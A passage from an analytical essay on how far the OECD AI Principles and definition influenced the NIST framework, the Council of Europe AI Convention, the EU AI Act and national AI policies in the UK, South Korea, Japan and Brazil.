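NIST is revising its framework, according to a banner on the online version of its *Executive Summary* (2023), but the banner does not link to a draft. The *Executive Summary* still credits the OECD for the definition, and NIST's *Audience* (2023), the online chapter on AI actors, credits it for the lifecycle diagram.

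In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. These instructions do not affect the definition, the lifecycle or the term "AI actor", so NIST could keep all three. But they move the framework away from the current OECD Recommendation. The United States had helped to adopt the Recommendation's 2024 passages on misinformation and environmental sustainability.

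The Action Plan also criticises international work on AI governance. It lists the OECD, the United Nations, the G7 and others as bodies that have proposed governance frameworks, and says too many of these efforts favour burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct. The plan supports co-operation among like-minded countries and does not single out the OECD's principles for criticism. On the day the plan was released, Trump ordered a programme to export American AI so that other countries would adopt American "standards, and governance models".

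Routine co-operation with the OECD has nevertheless continued. Government-appointed contact points add entries to the OECD's public database of national AI policies. They added the entry *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (OECD, 2026) on 6 May 2026 and one on Executive Order 14179 (OECD, 2026) four weeks later.

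## How far the principles themselves shaped later rules and national policy

The OECD's five values-based principles had much less effect on later rules than its definition of an AI system. The same themes appear in the NIST framework, the Convention and the AI Act, but the EU and the Council of Europe credit other sources for the duties they created. Several national governments report using the principles, mostly in strategies and non-binding guidelines.

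A legislature can copy a definition in full, but a principle such as transparency changes what companies do only after someone decides who must provide what to whom, and what happens if they don't.

### The five principles in the later texts

| OECD principle | NIST characteristic | Convention, Chapter III | AI Act, recital 27 | AI Act, high-risk requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | none | none | societal and environmental well-being | none |
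| Rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy | privacy-enhanced; fair, with harmful bias managed | dignity and autonomy; equality and non-discrimination; privacy | human agency and oversight; privacy and data governance; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | human oversight; data governance |
| Transparency and explainability | accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable | transparency and oversight | transparency | transparency and information for deployers |
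| Robustness, security and safety | valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient | reliability | technical robustness and safety | accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Accountability | accountable and transparent | accountability and responsibility | accountability | risk management; documentation; record-keeping |

The NIST column follows NIST's *Crosswalk*, a draft for comment that matches all seven of the agency's characteristics of trustworthy AI with terms from the OECD Recommendation. The *Crosswalk* also compares them with the proposed AI Act, a 2020 executive order on federal agencies' use of AI, and the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and most of the seven have counterparts there too. It shows that the texts share themes, but it does not show that NIST took its list from the OECD.

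Inclusive growth is the only OECD principle for which NIST listed no counterpart. It is also the principle closest to the OECD's economic mandate, so borrowing from the OECD would be easiest to recognise there. The AI Act has no high-risk requirement on growth or well-being, and the Council of Europe notes that its treaty "does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects" of AI. The other four principles do recur, but nearly every other statement on AI ethics also contains them.

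### Transparency, from aspiration to legal duty

Suppose that a bank buys an AI system to score loan applicants, and refuses a loan because one applicant's score is low.

Under the OECD Recommendation, the developer and the bank are both AI actors, and both "should commit to transparency and responsible disclosure". This is meant to help people understand broadly what AI systems can and cannot do, know when they are dealing with one, understand an output that affects them, and challenge one that harms them. The developer and the bank should explain the data, factors or logic behind the score in plain language, but since 2024 only "where feasible and useful". The OECD does not divide this work between them, and it gives the applicant no way to complain if both do nothing.

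The bank could also choose to follow the NIST framework, which distinguishes transparency (what happened in the system), explainability (how the system reached its output) and interpretability (why it reached that output and what the output means to the user). These distinctions could help the bank decide what to record and what to ask of its supplier, but they give the applicant no claim against the bank.

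The Convention requires states that are party to it to adopt or maintain measures that make AI systems suitably transparent, and to ensure that people can obtain a remedy when a system violates their human rights. According to the Council of Europe, affected people should receive information clear enough to use in proceedings about the decision, and should be able to complain to a competent authority. These duties apply only if the system can "significantly affect human rights", and an applicant contesting a decision must show that the system at least "substantially informed" it. Each state decides what those phrases mean and whether to apply the treaty's principles directly to private banks.

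The EU AI Act divides transparency duties between the provider of a high-risk system and the bank that deploys it. Under *Article 13*, as reproduced by RGPD, the provider must design the system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The bank must tell applicants that it uses high-risk AI in decisions about them, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains in *Obligations on deployers*. A separate article entitles applicants to an explanation of the system's role in the decision. Companies that break the rules for providers and deployers risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

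The bank does not have to comply with the high-risk rules yet. The AI part of the Digital Omnibus, which became law in July 2026, postponed them, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. They will apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027 and to AI in products such as machinery from 2 August 2028. Other transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot, have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations*.

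The OECD text could have suggested the aims of these EU rules, but it contains no category of high-risk systems, no division between provider and deployer, and no regulator or fines. The main duty in Article 13 also differs in substance from the OECD's principle, because it requires the provider to inform the deployer, such as a bank, while the OECD is mostly concerned with the people a system affects.

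### The sources that the EU and the Council of Europe credit

*Recital 27* of the EU AI Act cites the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* of April 2019 and lists their seven principles. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent body that the European Commission appointed in 2018, wrote the guidelines. Under *Recital 7*, the rules for high-risk systems should take the guidelines into account. Neither recital refers to the OECD.

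When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it wrote that it had derived the high-risk requirements from its expert group's guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tested, and that the requirements were "largely consistent" with other international principles. The Act's structure supports this account. Human oversight and data governance have their own headings in the guidelines and their own articles in the Act, while the OECD has no separate principle for either.

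The EU adapted the AI Act's means of enforcement from its product safety law, not from the expert group's work. Under product safety law, the maker of a lift or a toy must show that the product meets legal requirements before selling it. Providers of high-risk AI must likewise put their systems through a conformity assessment before sale and monitor them afterwards.

The OECD might still have influenced the Act indirectly, through the expert group. In *EU and OECD Ethics Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence*, written for the German think tank Centre for European Policy, Gasparotti (2019) compared the group's guidelines with the OECD principles. He found no major difference in content and fitted all seven EU requirements under the OECD's five principles. The EU text was 38 pages long and came with a questionnaire for developers, while the OECD's principles took up one page.

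The two groups worked at almost the same time:

| Date | EU expert group | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| May–June 2018 | starts work | agrees to form an expert group |
| September 2018 | drafting | expert group's first meeting |
| December 2018 | publishes its draft | drafting |
| February–March 2019 | revising | expert group's last meeting; committee approves the draft |
| April–May 2019 | publishes the final guidelines | ministers adopt the Recommendation |

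The OECD's experts could read the EU draft before their last meeting. Ideas could also have passed from the OECD to the EU, because Gasparotti found Commission staff among the OECD group's members, alongside people from UNESCO and the engineers' association IEEE. He infers that the OECD worked closely with these organisations to align its principles with theirs. Some exchange therefore seems very likely, but the dates do not show which group was the main source.

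Gasparotti's own table is also evidence against simple copying. It lists the EU requirement of human agency and oversight opposite four of the five OECD principles, which suggests that each group organised similar ideas in its own way. The groups also differed in membership. Government representatives made up 46% of the OECD's group but none of the EU's, which drew 42% of its members from industry.

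The Council of Europe gave its negotiators less freedom to choose their sources. It had instructed them to build the treaty on its own standards for human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it notes that the provisions are meant to apply existing human rights to AI, not to create new ones. For the article on remedies, the drafters used terms from the European Convention on Human Rights, the UN's covenant on civil and political rights, and the American Convention on Human Rights. For equality and privacy, they referred to existing human rights and data protection law. They list the OECD Recommendation among seven items they took into account, but they do not credit it for any of the principles in Chapter III.

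OECD vocabulary is easier to find in the commentary, where the drafters write that AI systems should be understandable to "appropriate artificial intelligence actors" and "relevant stakeholders". They also recommend "controlled environments" in which companies can test AI under a regulator's supervision. The OECD had recommended a "controlled environment" for testing in 2019, in its advice to governments rather than in the five principles. But the Commission used the same phrase in its 2021 proposal and added direct supervision by the authorities, as the treaty's drafters do, so the EU is the more likely immediate source of this recommendation.

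### Later texts that changed the OECD's principles

Other policy work also influenced the OECD. In its 2024 report on implementation, the OECD proposed adding privacy to the heading of the second principle, partly to match priorities in the proposed AI Act and the NIST framework. It also traced the passage on overriding or retiring dangerous systems to discussions about losing control of AI, including those at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

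Two other changes match earlier texts that the OECD does not credit. In 2019 the OECD asked for safeguards such as "capacity for human determination". In 2024 it changed this to "capacity for human agency and oversight", the last four words of which had been the title of the EU expert group's first requirement since 2019. The OECD also narrowed "bias" to "harmful bias", a term in NIST's list of characteristics since January 2023. The OECD explains that it meant bias that leads to unfairness or discrimination, and does not mention NIST on this point. It probably borrowed the EU wording, which is distinctive. "Harmful bias" is a more ordinary phrase, so NIST is only a possible source.

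### The OECD's account of its own influence

The OECD's boldest description of its role is in a post on its AI website about the 2023 definition. The post says the update reinforces the "foundational position" of the OECD and its principles "in the international AI governance landscape". A disclaimer adds that the opinions are the authors' and not necessarily those of the OECD or its members.

Most official claims are narrower. On its overview page, the OECD states that the EU, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations use its definition of an AI system and its lifecycle. This overstates the AI Act's use, since the Act does not define the lifecycle, and the OECD does not claim on that page that these bodies use the principles. In its 2026 due diligence guidance, the OECD again refers only to its definition, listing the NIST framework, the AI Act, the Convention and a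 guide by the Association of Southeast Asian Nations as texts that adopt it, cite it or "only slightly deviate from" it.

The glossary in the same guidance shows that frameworks with a shared definition of an AI system can still define "risk" differently. In the AI Act, risk combines the probability and severity of harm to interests that EU law protects. NIST also counts positive effects, so a risk can be an opportunity. In the OECD's guidance, risk means possible harm to people, the environment or society, including harm that a company is linked to only through a supplier or customer. A company following all three could therefore have to carry out three different risk assessments.

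The OECD wrote in its 2024 report that countries "have started codifying OECD AI Principles" into binding law, though with "key differences in approach". Legal scholars have put more weight on the differences. In a comparative survey, Cole (2024), in *AI Regulation and Governance*, found that codes and guidelines were multiplying worldwide while binding law remained rare. Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, contrasts the EU's binding rules with the ethics guidelines and recommendations that most other regulators had issued. Both accounts are consistent with governments sharing a vocabulary but disagreeing about what to require. Neither scholar measures how much of that vocabulary came from the OECD.

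### Counting national policies

The OECD's broadest evidence comes from its database of national AI policies. In January 2024, the database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, and Adherents and the EU had reported 850 of them. The OECD counted 41 Adherents with a national AI strategy, compared with a few countries in 2017. It linked more than 300 initiatives to the principle on inclusive growth and well-being, and about 400 to the recommendation on a digital ecosystem. The OECD says the database now covers more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations.

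These numbers show how active governments have been, but not why. National officials report the policies, and the OECD files them under principles so broad that almost any AI policy fits at least one. The 400 initiatives on a digital ecosystem include uses of AI against COVID-19, which governments would presumably have tried without the Principles. The other 170 initiatives in the database came from jurisdictions that had not signed the Recommendation.

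Several policies consistent with the OECD principles predate the Recommendation of May 2019, so it cannot have caused them. The OECD cites two laws from 2016, a French law on government algorithms and the EU's data protection regulation, as examples of its transparency principle at work. According to Gasparotti, the EU's AI strategy of April 2018 aimed to increase investment in research, prepare for social and economic change, and provide a suitable ethical and legal framework. All three aims resemble recommendations that the OECD made to governments a year later. Companies including Google, IBM, SAP and Sony had also published ethical principles by mid-2019. Governments were already moving in this direction, and the spread of AI strategies after 2019 may simply have continued the trend.

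To separate the OECD's effect from that trend, researchers would need to compare Adherents with similar countries that did not sign, or trace distinctive OECD phrases through national texts. No published study appears to have isolated the effect by either method.

The OECD also surveyed the Adherents. Most respondents reported positive outcomes from adhering, and several said the principles had helped to shape their national strategies. Some complained that the principles were hard to turn into practical measures, and several thought regulation was needed as well. The response rate seems to have been low. Of the 46 Adherents, 17 answered a question about the opportunities of generative AI, and only seven answered the one about its risks.

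### Four countries

The clearest link between the OECD principles and national policy is in the United Kingdom. Its 2023 white paper on AI regulation set out five principles for existing regulators to apply in their own sectors, without a new law. In the same report, the OECD writes that these principles "reflect" and are "based on" its own, and that the white paper "aligns directly" with them. Only "based on" means that the UK principles came from the OECD's, but the similar wording of the two sets supports this. The UK's "safety, security and robustness" is the OECD's "robustness, security and safety" in reverse order, and "transparency and explainability" appears in both. The UK left out inclusive growth and made contestability and redress a separate principle, which the OECD treats as part of transparency.

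South Korea reported that it had built the OECD's principles into its national AI strategy, its ethical standards and its plan for trustworthy AI. It then issued the ethics guidelines in December 2020, a checklist for applying them in February 2022, and more detailed guidance for particular sectors in April 2023. The principles could plausibly have reached daily practice this way, but the evidence is the government's own account, relayed by the OECD, and all these steps were guidance or strategy. South Korea passed its binding law, the AI Basic Act, in December 2024, after the OECD's report, so the report is not evidence of where the law's duties came from.

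The direction of influence is less clear for Japan. The OECD lists Japan's guidelines on AI research and development and its human-centric AI principles among national guidelines "largely aligned" with its own. But Japan published the guidelines in 2017 and the principles in March 2019, before the OECD's ministers adopted the Recommendation. Japan took part in the OECD's work, so it may have helped shape the OECD's principles as well as drawn on them. OECD influence is more plausible in Japan's later AI guidelines for business, since the OECD reports that Japan referred to the Recommendation when drafting them.

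The evidence of influence is weakest for Brazil. The OECD includes Brazil's bill 2338/2023 in its survey of countries writing the principles into law, but identifies no passage that Brazil borrowed. The bill would classify systems by risk, set up a supervisory authority and create rules on civil liability, none of which the principles contain. Brazil and the UK have both adhered to the five principles since 2019, but the UK initially chose to have no AI law, so governments that accept the principles can evidently still disagree about whether to legislate.
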